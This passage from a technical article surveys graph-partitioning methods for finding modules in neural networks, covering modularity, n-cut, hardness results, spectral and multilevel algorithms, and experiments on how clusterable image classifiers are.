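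Putting everything in one group always gives Q = 0, so the maximum Q is never negative. Meeks and Skerman (2018), in *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph*, note that in the best partition every group is connected (if the graph has no isolated nodes), and no group consists of a single node that has edges. They also point out that many kinds of random graph have high maximum modularity. Q subtracts what chance would give for a partition fixed in advance, but maximising Q means searching all partitions, which can find groups in noise. A high Q therefore means little until it is compared with the Q of suitable random graphs.

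The chance model is also a questionable fit for neural networks. It assigns an expected weight of 0.1375 to the connection between a1 and b1, although neurons in the same layer of this network cannot be connected. If the model allowed only connections between adjacent layers, separating the first layer from the rest would score 0 instead of −0.125. Similarly, Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that a model of random connections gives the right baseline for how similar two units should be.

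### The same function with different modules

Suppose we now multiply a2's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10. With ReLU the two changes cancel, so the network computes the same function, but its graph is different.

| Split | Cut before | n-cut before | Q before | Cut after | n-cut after | Q after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1, a2, a3 / b1, b2, b3 | 0.4 | 0.182 | 0.409 | 1.21 | 0.289 | 0.224 |
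| a1, a2 / a3, b1, b2, b3 | 1.3 | 0.630 | 0.173 | 1.21 | 0.281 | 0.233 |
| a1, b1 / a2, b2, a3, b3 | 2.2 | 1.333 | −0.125 | 12.1 | 1.833 | −0.413 |

Both n-cut and Q are now better when a3 is grouped with the b's. Before the change, a3's edge from a2 was ten times as strong as its edge from b2, and now the two are equal. But a2's influence on a3 is unchanged, because its activation grew by the same factor that the weight shrank by.

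When Filan and colleagues train networks to be more clusterable, they prevent training from improving the score just by rescaling neurons. After every training step, they rescale each hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias sum to 2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. The same procedure would give both versions of the six-neuron network identical weights. This rule is only a convention, since fixing the size of each neuron's outgoing weights instead would also remove the ambiguity, and could lead to different modules. I expect strong modules to survive either choice, so trying both is an easy check on any partition that comes from weights alone.

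### The resolution limit

Q has another weakness, which shows up as the graph gets larger. If two groups A and B have edge weight e(A,B) between them, merging them changes Q by

e(A,B)/m − vol(A)·vol(B)/(2m²),

so a merger raises Q whenever e(A,B) is more than vol(A)·vol(B)/2m. This threshold depends on m, the total weight of the whole graph. As the rest of the graph grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and eventually even a very weak connection is enough to justify a merger.

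For example, suppose a network consists of several unconnected copies of the original six-neuron network. In each copy, the a's and b's have volume 4.4 each and a weight of 0.4 between them. With five copies, splitting every copy by letter gives Q = 0.809, and treating each copy as one module gives 0.800. With six copies, splitting gives 0.826 and treating each copy as one module gives 0.833. Adding the sixth copy therefore makes it better to merge the a's and b's in every copy, even though the copies are unconnected. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this effect in a 2006 paper and called it the resolution limit.

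In a graph with a million edges of weight 1, the rule merges any two groups with volumes below about 1,400 if even one edge joins them. Maximising Q over a whole language model could therefore merge small modules into larger groups, so finding only a few large groups wouldn't be good evidence that there are no small modules. Q values from graphs of different sizes also aren't comparable, since adding more copies raises Q without making any copy more modular.

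The Constant Potts objective avoids the limit by comparing each group with a fixed density. It maximises

Σ [ e(C) − γ · n_C(n_C − 1)/2 ],

where n_C is the number of units in the group and γ is a number that the researcher chooses. Every pair of units in the same group costs γ, so a group is worthwhile only if its average weight per pair is above γ. Merging two groups helps if the weight between them exceeds γ·n_A·n_B, however large the rest of the graph is. For the original six neurons, the split by letter is best for every γ between about 0.044 and 0.5, and adding copies does not change that range.

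The drawback is that someone has to choose γ, and its meaning depends on the scale of the weights. Removing the resolution limit does not make the weights less arbitrary. After a2 is rescaled, no value of γ makes the split by letter best, because merging the two groups is better when γ is below 0.134, and removing a3 from the a's is better when γ is above 0.05.

### Why exact optimisation is hard

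The minimum cut is easy to compute because the sizes of the groups don't matter. Rewarding or requiring balance introduces the problem of dividing a list of numbers into collections with equal sums.

Andreev and Räcke, in *Balanced Graph Partitioning*, give a short proof that balanced partition is hard. They start from 3-Partition, which is NP-hard even if all the numbers are small. Its input is 3k whole numbers that add up to kS, each strictly between S/4 and S/2, and the question is whether they can be split into k triples that each add up to S. For each number, the proof builds a separate clique, which is a set of that many nodes with an edge between every pair. The cliques together form one graph, and the task is to partition it into k equal groups.

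When k = 3 and S = 20, nine cliques of sizes 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 fit into three groups of 20 nodes, as 6+6+8, 6+7+7 and 6+7+7, so no edge is cut. Cliques of sizes 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 9 and 9 also have 60 nodes in total, but any three of them have 18, 21 or 24. Any partition into three groups of 20 must therefore split a clique, which cuts at least one edge. An algorithm that always found the best balanced partition would thus solve 3-Partition. So would an algorithm that only guaranteed a cut within some fixed multiple of the smallest, because when the smallest cut is zero, any multiple of it is also zero. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do either when k is part of the input.

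For Q, Brandes and colleagues also start from 3-Partition. Their graph has k large cliques and one extra node for each number, connected to all the cliques. They show that the best partition keeps each clique whole, separates the cliques from one another, and puts each extra node with one of them. Q reaches a certain value only if the numbers assigned to each clique add up to the same total. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016) proves that, at least for graphs that allow several edges between the same two nodes, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any partition has Q above zero, the score for leaving the graph undivided.

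The hardness proof for n-cut is in an appendix to Shi and Malik's paper, where they credit it to Christos Papadimitriou. It uses a grid with very heavy edges in the left and right columns, very light horizontal edges, and a middle column whose edge weights are the numbers to be divided. A good partition separates the left column from the right by cutting only light edges. The cut is the same whichever side each number goes to, so the n-cut is lowest when the two sides have equal volume. Finding the minimum therefore means finding a subset of the numbers that adds up to exactly half the total.

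In this last proof, a perfect division and a near miss can differ in n-cut by a fraction of only about 1/c², where c is half the sum of all edge weights in the graph, and the construction makes c large. A difference that small wouldn't matter to anyone searching for modules. The result rules out a fast method that is always exactly right, but it doesn't rule out one that always comes close.

### Do the proofs apply to layered networks?

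Balanced partition is no easier on the weight graph of an MLP. This graph has edges only between adjacent layers, so it can't contain a clique of three or more neurons. But the hardness argument only requires the nodes representing each number to form a connected subgraph, so a chain of neurons that zigzags between two layers works as well as a clique.

That version uses a network in many disconnected pieces, but connected graphs are hard too. Feldmann (2011) proves in *Fast Balanced Partitioning is Hard Even on Grids and Trees* that the best way to divide a tree or a grid into k equal groups is hard to find, even approximately. Both graphs are layered, a tree by distance from the root and a grid by diagonals. Finding the best split of either into two equal groups takes polynomial time, so the difficulty there comes from having many groups. Some other layered graphs are hard to split optimally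 even into two. Hanaka and colleagues report that minimum bisection is NP-hard on unweighted bipartite graphs, which have two layers.

Papadimitriou's proof uses a grid, so n-cut is also NP-hard on layered graphs. *On Complexity of Isoperimetric Problems on Trees* (Daneshgar, 2010) gives a similar result for weighted trees, where the objective is the average share of weight leaving each of k groups.

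The hardness results for Q are less complete, because Brandes and colleagues' proof depends on cliques. *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) covers a version of Q for two-layer graphs, in which the chance model only allows edges between the layers. The original proof does apply to some graphs built from activity, because covariance graphs can contain cliques. Any pattern of zeros and ones can appear as the covariances between different units if the units' variances are large enough.

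Extra requirements that seem natural for a neural network do not make the problem easy either. A researcher might want information to flow between the groups without loops. *Graph Partitioning with Acyclicity Constraints* (2017) shows that partitioning under this requirement is NP-complete for two exactly equal groups. A researcher might also want each group to contain an equal share of every layer. *Partitioning Hypergraphs is Hard* (2022) studies this requirement in a model that treats a unit and everything it feeds as a single connection. It shows that deciding whether some partition splits no connection between groups can be as hard as deciding whether a graph's nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour.

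### What this means for a trained network

These are all worst-case results, and their proofs use graphs built to encode arithmetic problems. Training isn't designed to produce such graphs, and none of the proofs shows that it produces them.

Finding the best partition is provably easier on graphs with low treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. Given a suitable tree-like description of a graph with treewidth t, Hanaka and colleagues' algorithm finds the best bisection in time proportional to 2^t(tn)². Meeks and Skerman show that maximising Q also takes polynomial time when the treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Neither result helps much with ordinary dense layers. Two fully connected layers of 256 neurons already have a treewidth of 256, which makes the factor 2^t about 10⁷⁷. Heavy pruning might lower the treewidth, but it would have to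 remove most of the connections.

In practice, researchers use heuristics, which limits what they can conclude. If a heuristic finds a partition with a low n-cut, anyone can check its score. If it finds only high values, the network may have no good partition, or the search may have missed one. The same is true if it finds only low values of Q. When researchers compare two networks, one may score better only because its graph was easier to search. Running the heuristic from many starting points makes these errors less likely, but only a proved bound on the best possible score can rule them out.

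## Partitioning algorithms and what each one guarantees

Several fast algorithms usually find good partitions, and some also give a proved bound on how good any partition of the graph could be.

### Spectral clustering

A partition puts each unit wholly inside one group, and this all-or-nothing choice makes the search hard. Spectral clustering drops the requirement. It gives each unit i a real number x_i and looks for numbers that differ little between strongly connected units. For two groups it minimises

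Σ A_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ d_i x_i²,

where the first sum runs over the edges and d_i is the total edge weight at unit i. The numbers must also satisfy Σ d_i x_i = 0, since otherwise giving every unit the same number would score a perfect zero.

Linear algebra solves this relaxed problem exactly. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the d_i, and let L = D⁻¹(D − A) be the normalised Laplacian. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers u that satisfies Lu = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue, λ₁, is always 0, and its eigenvector has all entries equal. The second smallest, λ₂, is the lowest value the ratio can take, and its eigenvector gives the x_i.

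For k groups, Filan and colleagues use k eigenvectors:

1. Compute L from the edge weights.
2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each unit k coordinates, which are its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Run k-means on the resulting points. This assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

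An iterative solver finds the eigenvectors by repeated multiplication. Each multiplication takes time proportional to the number of edges, and the solver needs more multiplications when the eigenvalues are close together. The groups k-means finds can depend on where the centres start. Filan and colleagues used 10 random starts by default and 100 for large image classifiers, whose clusterings were less stable.

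### What the eigenvalues prove

The conductance of a two-way split is its cut divided by the smaller of the two volumes. The n-cut of the same split is always between one and two times its conductance. If φ is the lowest conductance of any split, Cheeger's inequality states that

λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂).

Cheeger's original result was about curved surfaces, and Dodziuk and, separately, Alon and Milman proved versions for graphs in the mid-1980s.

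The lower bound follows from the relaxation. For any split into S and the rest, setting x_i to 1/vol(S) inside S and −1/vol(rest) outside it makes the ratio above equal the split's n-cut. Since λ₂ is the minimum of that ratio over all lists of numbers, no two-way split has an n-cut below λ₂ or a conductance below λ₂/2.

For the six-neuron network of the previous section, λ₂ is 0.182, so no two-way split has a conductance below 0.091. The split by letter has exactly this conductance, so we know it is optimal without checking the other 30 splits. After a2 is rescaled, λ₂ is 0.199, while the best split has an n-cut of 0.281. The bound still holds, but it no longer proves that this split is optimal.

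The same argument works for k groups and shows that their n-cut is at least λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_k. The six-neuron network has eigenvalues 0, 0.182, 1, 1, 1.818 and 2, so any three-way split has an n-cut of at least 1.182, and the best one has an n-cut of 1.485. Spectral clustering already computes these eigenvalues, so researchers who report an n-cut could also report the lower bound. If the bound is high, the network has no partition with a low n-cut.

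### The threshold cut, and why k-means is different

The upper bound in Cheeger's inequality comes with an algorithm. It sorts the units by their entries in the second eigenvector, tries every cut-off point in that order, and keeps the split with the lowest conductance. This threshold cut always has a conductance of at most √(2λ₂), and so at most 2√φ. If the best split has a conductance of 0.01, the threshold cut is only guaranteed to have a conductance of at most 0.2, which is 20 times higher. This ratio is largest for networks with very clear modules, because their best splits have the lowest conductance.

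The method can fail on deep networks. Suppose we extend the six-neuron network to seven layers, keeping the weight of 1 between neurons with matching letters and 0.1 otherwise. The split by letter still has a conductance of 0.091. But the second eigenvector now varies only with depth, so every threshold separates early layers from late ones, and the best such split has a conductance of 0.2. With 101 layers and cross weights of 0.001, the best threshold split has ten times the conductance of the split by letter. A researcher who finds that spectral clustering divides a deep network into blocks of layers should check further eigenvectors for modules that run side by side.

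Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan extended Cheeger's inequality to k groups. Let ρ(k) be the smallest number for which the graph has k non-overlapping groups that each send at most that share of their volume outside. Then

λ_k/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ C·k²·√λ_k,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the graph. The groups may leave some units out. Adding the leftover units to the group with the largest volume gives a true partition and weakens the bound by a factor of at most k − 1.

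The upper bound is of little use for the 12 groups that Filan and colleagues look for. The fraction of a group's volume that leaves it can't exceed 1, and even if C were 1, the bound would be 144√λ₁₂, which is below 1 only when λ₁₂ is below about 0.00005. The paper that gives this bound also gives one proportional to √(λ₂ₖ log k), which has a much smaller factor but needs twice as many small eigenvalues.

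These upper bounds also apply only to the rounding procedures in their proofs. The k-means step minimises distances between points, not conductance or n-cut, and it may not find the minimum. Peng, Sun and Zanetti proved in 2015 that k-means still recovers groups close to the best ones if λ_{k+1} is much larger than ρ(k), which means the graph has k clear groups and no natural way to split them further. Without such a gap, the n-cut from spectral clustering with k-means has no comparable guarantee. The lower bounds apply to every partition, including those k-means finds.

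### Linear and semidefinite relaxations

Other relaxations give guarantees that do not weaken when the best split is very good. They are usually applied to the uniform sparsest cut, the split that minimises cut(S) / (|S| · |rest|), where |S| is the number of units in S. The denominator is largest when the two sides are equal. This problem is closely related to the two-group n-cut, because replacing the numbers of units with volumes gives the n-cut divided by the total volume of the graph.

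Leighton and Rao's method uses a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

1. Assign a distance to every pair of units. The distances must add up to 1 and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that no detour is shorter than the direct route.
2. Choose the distances that minimise Σ A_ij · distance(i, j).
3. Grow clusters around chosen units, stopping each one at a radius where little edge weight crosses its boundary, and use the clusters to find a sparse cut.

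Every split corresponds to a valid set of distances, with zero between units on the same side and one fixed value between units on opposite sides. The optimum of the linear program is therefore a lower bound on the sparsest cut. The cut found in the last step is within a factor of O(log n) of this bound, meaning a constant times log n. The gap can be this large on expanders, which are sparse graphs where every split cuts many edges. The size of the linear program is also a problem, because a network with 10,000 units has 50 million distances and about 500 billion triangle constraints.

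Arora, Rao and Vazirani improved the factor to O(√log n) with a semidefinite program that assigns each unit a vector. The squared distances between vectors replace the distances above and must also satisfy the triangle inequality. Without that constraint, the program would be an eigenvalue problem like the one in spectral clustering, so the method combines the spectral and distance-based approaches. In the main case of the proof, two large sets of units are at least a constant over √log n apart, and the algorithm finds a sparse cut by sorting units by their distance from one of the sets.

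For a network of 10,000 units, the natural logarithm of the number of units is 9.2 and its square root is 3.0, but these are not the actual ratios because the bounds hide constant factors. Solving the basic semidefinite program is too slow for large networks. Sherman later showed how to get essentially the same guarantee from a series of maximum-flow computations, which are much faster.

Arora, Rao and Vazirani prove the same factor for conductance, so the guarantee also covers two-group n-cut, which is at most twice the conductance. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (Szyfelbein and Dereniowski, 2026) extends the guarantee to problems that measure the cut in one graph and its balance in a second, the demand graph. It proves a factor of O(√log n) for a score that divides the cut by the product of the two sides' volumes in the demand graph. If both graphs are the network itself, this score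 is a fixed multiple of two-group n-cut.

For k groups of equal size, Szyfelbein and Dereniowski cite an algorithm by Krauthgamer, Naor and Schwartz with an approximation factor of O(√(log n · log k)). Its groups may be up to twice the target size, but the factor is measured against the best cut into equal groups. Researchers who don't want to choose k can build a hierarchy by repeatedly splitting each group at an approximately sparsest cut. The standard objective for a hierarchy sums each edge's weight times the size of the smallest group containing both ends, and this method comes within a factor of O(√log n) of the minimum.

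### Multilevel partitioners

METIS, a program by Karypis and Kumar, is designed for speed. It has three stages.

1. Coarsening: pair up neighbouring units, preferring heavy edges, and merge each pair into one node. Repeat until only a small graph is left.
2. Initial partition: divide the small graph into k groups of nearly equal weight.
3. Refinement: undo the merges one level at a time. At each level, move nodes near the boundaries between groups if this lowers the cut without upsetting the balance.

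Coarsening lets the algorithm move whole clusters of units early on, which is hard to do when moving one unit at a time. On the six-neuron network, the first round can merge a1 with a2 and b1 with b2, which starts to form the modules. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of edges.

METIS has no approximation guarantee. Refinement may not repair an early merge that joins units from different modules. The balance requirement is probably a bigger concern for neural networks. By default, the k-way version allows groups to exceed equal size by only about 3%, so a network with modules of 900 and 100 units would be divided roughly in half. METIS also requires whole-number edge weights, so researchers have to scale and round the weights of a trained network, which can distort the small ones.

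### Louvain and Leiden

Louvain, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, is a local search for partitions with a high modularity score Q. Every unit starts in its own group. The algorithm visits the units in turn and moves each one to the neighbouring group that gives the largest increase in Q, or leaves it in place if no move raises Q. The merger formula in the previous section gives the change in Q from adding one unit to a group. When no move raises Q, Louvain turns each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

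In the six-neuron network, joining a1 to a2 raises Q by 0.165, while joining a1 to b2 would lower Q by 0.040. The algorithm puts the a's and b's in separate groups and stops there, because merging the two groups would lower Q. Each pass over the units takes time proportional to the number of edges. A few passes are usually enough, although there is no useful general bound on the number of passes.

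Louvain can produce disconnected groups. This happens when the only unit linking two halves of a group moves to another group, and the halves stay together with no edge between them. Once Louvain has turned the group into a single node, it cannot separate them. In 2019 experiments by Traag, Waltman and van Eck, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected.

Their alternative, Leiden, adds a step between the moves and the merging. It splits each group back into single units, then joins only well-connected parts within that group. The resulting parts, which may be smaller than the original group, become the nodes of the next graph, so later moves can still split the group. Traag and colleagues prove that every group Leiden returns is connected, and that running Leiden repeatedly converges to a partition where moving any subset of a group to another group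 would not raise the score.

This is still only a local optimum, and a quite different partition could have a much higher Q. Connectedness is also a weak guarantee in a dense network. In two fully connected layers with no zero weights, any group with a unit from each layer is connected, however small the weights are. The guarantee is more informative when the researcher has removed weak edges, as in the neuron graphs of Shilov and colleagues. Lange and colleagues also caution that the community-detection method they used was developed and tested mainly on unweighted graphs.

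Other algorithms have only a weak guarantee for Q. Kawase, Matsui and Miyauchi gave a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a partition whose Q is within 0.421 of the maximum. The maximum for the six-neuron network is 0.409, so an algorithm could put all six neurons in one group, which gives a Q of zero, and still satisfy the guarantee.

### How much better could the guarantees be?

The table shows the best guarantees described above and the known limits on improving them. The factors leave out constants.

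| Problem | Best guarantee | Out of reach in polynomial time | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k exactly equal groups, for any k | None of this kind | Any fixed ratio | P ≠ NP |
| Groups of limited size, with some slack | √(log n · log k) | Any fixed ratio | Small-set expansion |
| Uniform sparsest cut | √log n | Any fixed ratio | Small-set expansion (or only P ≠ NP, if OpenAI's 2026 proof is correct) |
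| Two-group n-cut | √log n | Any fixed ratio | Small-set expansion (or only P ≠ NP, if OpenAI's 2026 proof is correct) |
| Modularity score Q | Within 0.421 of the maximum | Any fixed ratio | P ≠ NP |

The limit for Q follows from the hardness of deciding whether any partition of a graph with repeated edges scores above zero, which the previous section described. An algorithm that always came within a fixed ratio of the maximum would solve that problem, because it would return a positive score whenever one exists.

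For uniform sparsest cut, the hardness result that assumes only P ≠ NP is new and not yet settled. *Constant Factor Lasserre Integrality Gaps for Graph Partitioning Problems* (2012) described a wide gap between algorithms and hardness results, since nobody had shown that achieving some fixed ratio was NP-hard. An earlier result had ruled out ratios arbitrarily close to 1, but only under the assumption that NP problems have no subexponential-time algorithms. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve any fixed ratio if P ≠ NP, in a manuscript that is part of the release announced in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the proof is correct, the result carries over to two-group n-cut. Attaching a separate extra node to each unit by an extremely heavy edge gives all units almost the same volume, so minimising n-cut becomes almost the same as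 finding the sparsest cut.

*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed that month to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. A refutation wouldn't by itself undermine the earlier sparsest-cut result, which depends on the weaker assumption that NP-complete problems cannot all be solved in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε above zero.

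### Two conjectures in late 2026

Many limits on approximation depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the underlying problem as colouring the nodes of a graph when each edge has a rule that matches colours at one end with colours at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where almost all the rules can be satisfied from graphs where almost none can.

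OpenAI's October release includes a proof of the conjecture, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarises as a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT. Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026) was fairly sure that the proof is correct and pointed to a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Szyfelbein and Dereniowski kept the conjecture as an assumption in the 20 October version of their paper because the Lean version contained a "sorry", which marks a step without a proof. They also treated the sparsest-cut result as conditional because it had no Lean version. The small-set expansion hypothesis would separately imply the same limit for sparsest cut.

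The Unique Games Conjecture matters most for the non-uniform version of sparsest cut, where the researcher chooses how much separating each pair of units matters. Khot and Vishnoi showed that the conjecture, if true, rules out any constant approximation ratio for this problem. Chang, Naor and Ren proved in *Optimal Rounding for Sparsest Cut* that the best relaxation, a standard semidefinite program, is off by a factor of order √log n in the worst case.

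Non-uniform sparsest cut is hard to approximate even on graphs that are almost trees. Gupta, Talwar and Witmer (2013) proved that approximating it within a ratio of 17/16 is NP-hard at treewidth 2, and that any better algorithm for such graphs would give a better algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph in two to cut as much weight as possible. The October release includes a proof of the best possible hardness result for Max-Cut that doesn't use Unique Games. If that proof is correct, the two results together raise the hardness bound at treewidth 2 from 17/16 (about 1.06) to about 1.14.

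The small-set expansion hypothesis is still open. It concerns regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of edges, and sets containing a small fixed share δ of the nodes. According to the hypothesis, for a suitable δ it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some set of this size keeps almost all of its edges inside from graphs where every such set sends almost all of its edges out. The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the new proof does not settle the hypothesis. Two papers from November 2026, *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026), still assume it.

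If the hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm can avoid the square root in Cheeger's inequality. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state that it would then be NP-hard to distinguish graphs with conductance at most φ from graphs with conductance at least c√φ, for some constant c. The threshold cut's guarantee would therefore be close to the best a polynomial-time algorithm can give in terms of φ alone. Szyfelbein and Dereniowski also use the hypothesis to rule out fixed approximation ratios for groups of limited size, even when the algorithm's groups may be somewhat larger than those it is compared with.

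### From a low cut to the effect of ablation

All of these guarantees are about edge weights, conductance, n-cut or Q, and none limits how much the network's output changes when a researcher ablates a group.

Splitting the six-neuron network by letter gives the lowest possible conductance, but the two groups may still depend heavily on each other. Suppose on some input a2 has an activation of 1 and b2 an activation of 30. Neuron a3 then receives 1 × 1 = 1 from a2 and 0.1 × 30 = 3 from b2. Setting the b activations to zero therefore removes three quarters of a3's input, even though the edge from b2 is one of the weak ones that the partition cuts.

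To bound the effect of ablation using a low cut, a researcher also needs a limit on the activations. If no b neuron's activation can exceed B, removing the b's directly changes the inputs of the a's by at most 0.2B in total. Later layers can amplify this change, so the researcher also needs a limit on how much each layer can magnify a difference. Over dozens of layers, the product of these limits is usually too loose a bound to be useful. In practice, researchers find out what a group does by ablating it and running the network.

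## Partitions of image classifiers and other small networks

The first large tests of weight-graph partitioning, in 2020 and 2021, used small image classifiers. Training made these networks easier to divide, but usually by a modest amount. Later experiments gave reasons to doubt that the resulting groups have separate functions.

### Reading an n-cut

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. As training continued, they pruned the networks by gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero. They used spectral clustering to divide each network, including its input pixels and outputs, into 12 groups.

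If 12 groups of equal volume are fully mixed, a twelfth of each group's edge weight stays inside it and the rest goes to other groups, so the n-cut is 12 × 11/12 = 11. Groups with no connections between them would score 0. Untrained networks of this design score between 10.2 and 10.4, which means about 86% of the average group's edge weight leaves it. These scores are a little below 11 partly because edges only join adjacent layers, so a group concentrated in two neighbouring layers can keep more than a twelfth of its weight.

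Pruning could lower the n-cut even if training did not organise the weights, because a sparse, uneven graph has more weak places to cut. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times for each network, and clustered the shuffled networks. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights but destroys their arrangement. The table gives averages over five networks.

| Dataset and training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
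| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, not pruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST, L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |

On MNIST, training and pruning lower the n-cut by about 1.4, but the drop is still 1.1 in the shuffled networks. So roughly four fifths of the improvement comes from which weights the layers contain, and one fifth from how they are arranged. The remaining gap of 0.3 is small but statistically clear, at about ten standard deviations of the shuffled scores. With dropout, the arrangement accounts for almost half of the improvement, possibly in part because of the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found in dropout networks.

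Even in the dropout networks, about 70% of the average group's weight goes to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this study replaced, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Tiny groups and unreliable baselines

The L2 penalty (on squared weights) sometimes produced the misleading near-zero n-cuts mentioned earlier, which come from small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues retrained the affected networks, so their L2 averages include only runs without this problem.

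Islands may also explain the strange L1 result in the table. An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, tends to leave a few large weights and many negligible ones. Scattering the large ones at random probably creates many islands, which would give the shuffled networks very low scores. If so, the comparison is poor evidence of how well organised the trained networks are. The group sizes in the shuffled graphs are therefore also worth checking when using this baseline.

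The number of groups also matters. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, the conclusions for pruned networks were much the same as with 12, but with two groups no trained network scored below all of its shuffles. Both kinds of network had n-cuts of about 0.33. If every layer had the same total weight, a cut between early and late layers would score 0.4 however the weights were arranged, so a two-way split probably detects little besides depth.

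### What makes a network clusterable?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they squeezed pairs of images to half their width and placed them side by side. In the "same" version, both halves belong to one class, which is the correct label. In the "diff" version, the classes of the two halves are independent, and the correct label is the sum of the two class numbers modulo 10. A network could solve the "diff" task by processing each half separately and combining the results near the end.

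The prediction held on MNIST. After pruning, the "diff" networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while the "same" networks averaged 8.92 against 9.04. On Fashion-MNIST the "diff" networks had the higher n-cut (8.64 against 8.45), and their advantage over their shuffles was only slightly larger than that of the "same" networks. In another test, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either dataset alone. This counts against the idea, because separate regions for each kind of image should have made the n-cuts lower than both.

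The most informative control used images of random pixels with random labels. Networks couldn't learn 60,000 such images, and after pruning they had about the same n-cut as their shuffles (9.34 and 9.33). With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten had a lower n-cut than any of their shuffles, averaging 8.75 against 9.15. The 60,000-image result rules out the idea that gradient updates produce clusters whether or not the network learns. But memorising random labels has no obvious subtasks, and the networks that did it were as clusterable as ones trained on real digits. A low n-cut is therefore poor evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

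Convolutional networks gave less consistent results. Small pruned ones had an average n-cut of 10.46 on MNIST, worse than the 10.03 of their shuffles. VGG, a deeper design, did much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but only with both dropout and pruning (6.34 against 7.98). Filan and colleagues also compared six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, with 100 shuffles of each. Every network scored below at least 99 of its shuffles, though sometimes by very little. For example, ResNet-50 scored 4.125 and its shuffles averaged 4.185. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut at 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so almost all of its apparent modularity comes from its architecture, which has parallel branches.

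### Do the groups have separate functions?

Hod and colleagues divided each network into 16 groups of neurons, or 32 for ImageNet networks, and split every group by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They measured a piece's importance by how much test accuracy fell when they removed it. To measure its coherence, they optimised an image to excite all of its neurons at once and recorded the total activation, reasoning that neurons detecting related features should be easier to excite together.

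They summarised the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic is the average negative logarithm of each piece's percentile among its random sets, so a few exceptional pieces can raise it considerably. Its expected value by chance is 0.98. The effect measure, which describes the typical piece, is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the piece's score and μ is the mean score of its random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the piece scores about 10% higher than that mean.

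| Network and edges | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Coherence: Fisher | Coherence: effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP on MNIST, weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |

Clustering finds more clusters that are highly important than random selection. But the typical cluster isn't always important, and on CIFAR-10 the typical weight-based cluster mattered less than a random set. Coherence was usually slightly above chance, and the effect was large only for activation-based clusters on CIFAR-10. Clusters rarely specialised by class. On average, removing one usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random set. The exceptions were VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty,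 where the effect measure was slightly above 1 for three of the four clustering methods. Specialisation was clearest on the half-image digits, where almost every first-layer group responded mainly to one side of the picture.

Redundancy could produce some of these results, because a group of near-identical neurons is coherent without performing a separate subtask. Hod and colleagues also trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should make them less redundant. The importance effect for weight-based clusters rose from 0.68 to 1.03, so redundancy probably isn't the main source of importance. The same comparison isn't possible for coherence, because the published coherence table repeats the importance experiment's numbers for these networks, apparently by mistake.

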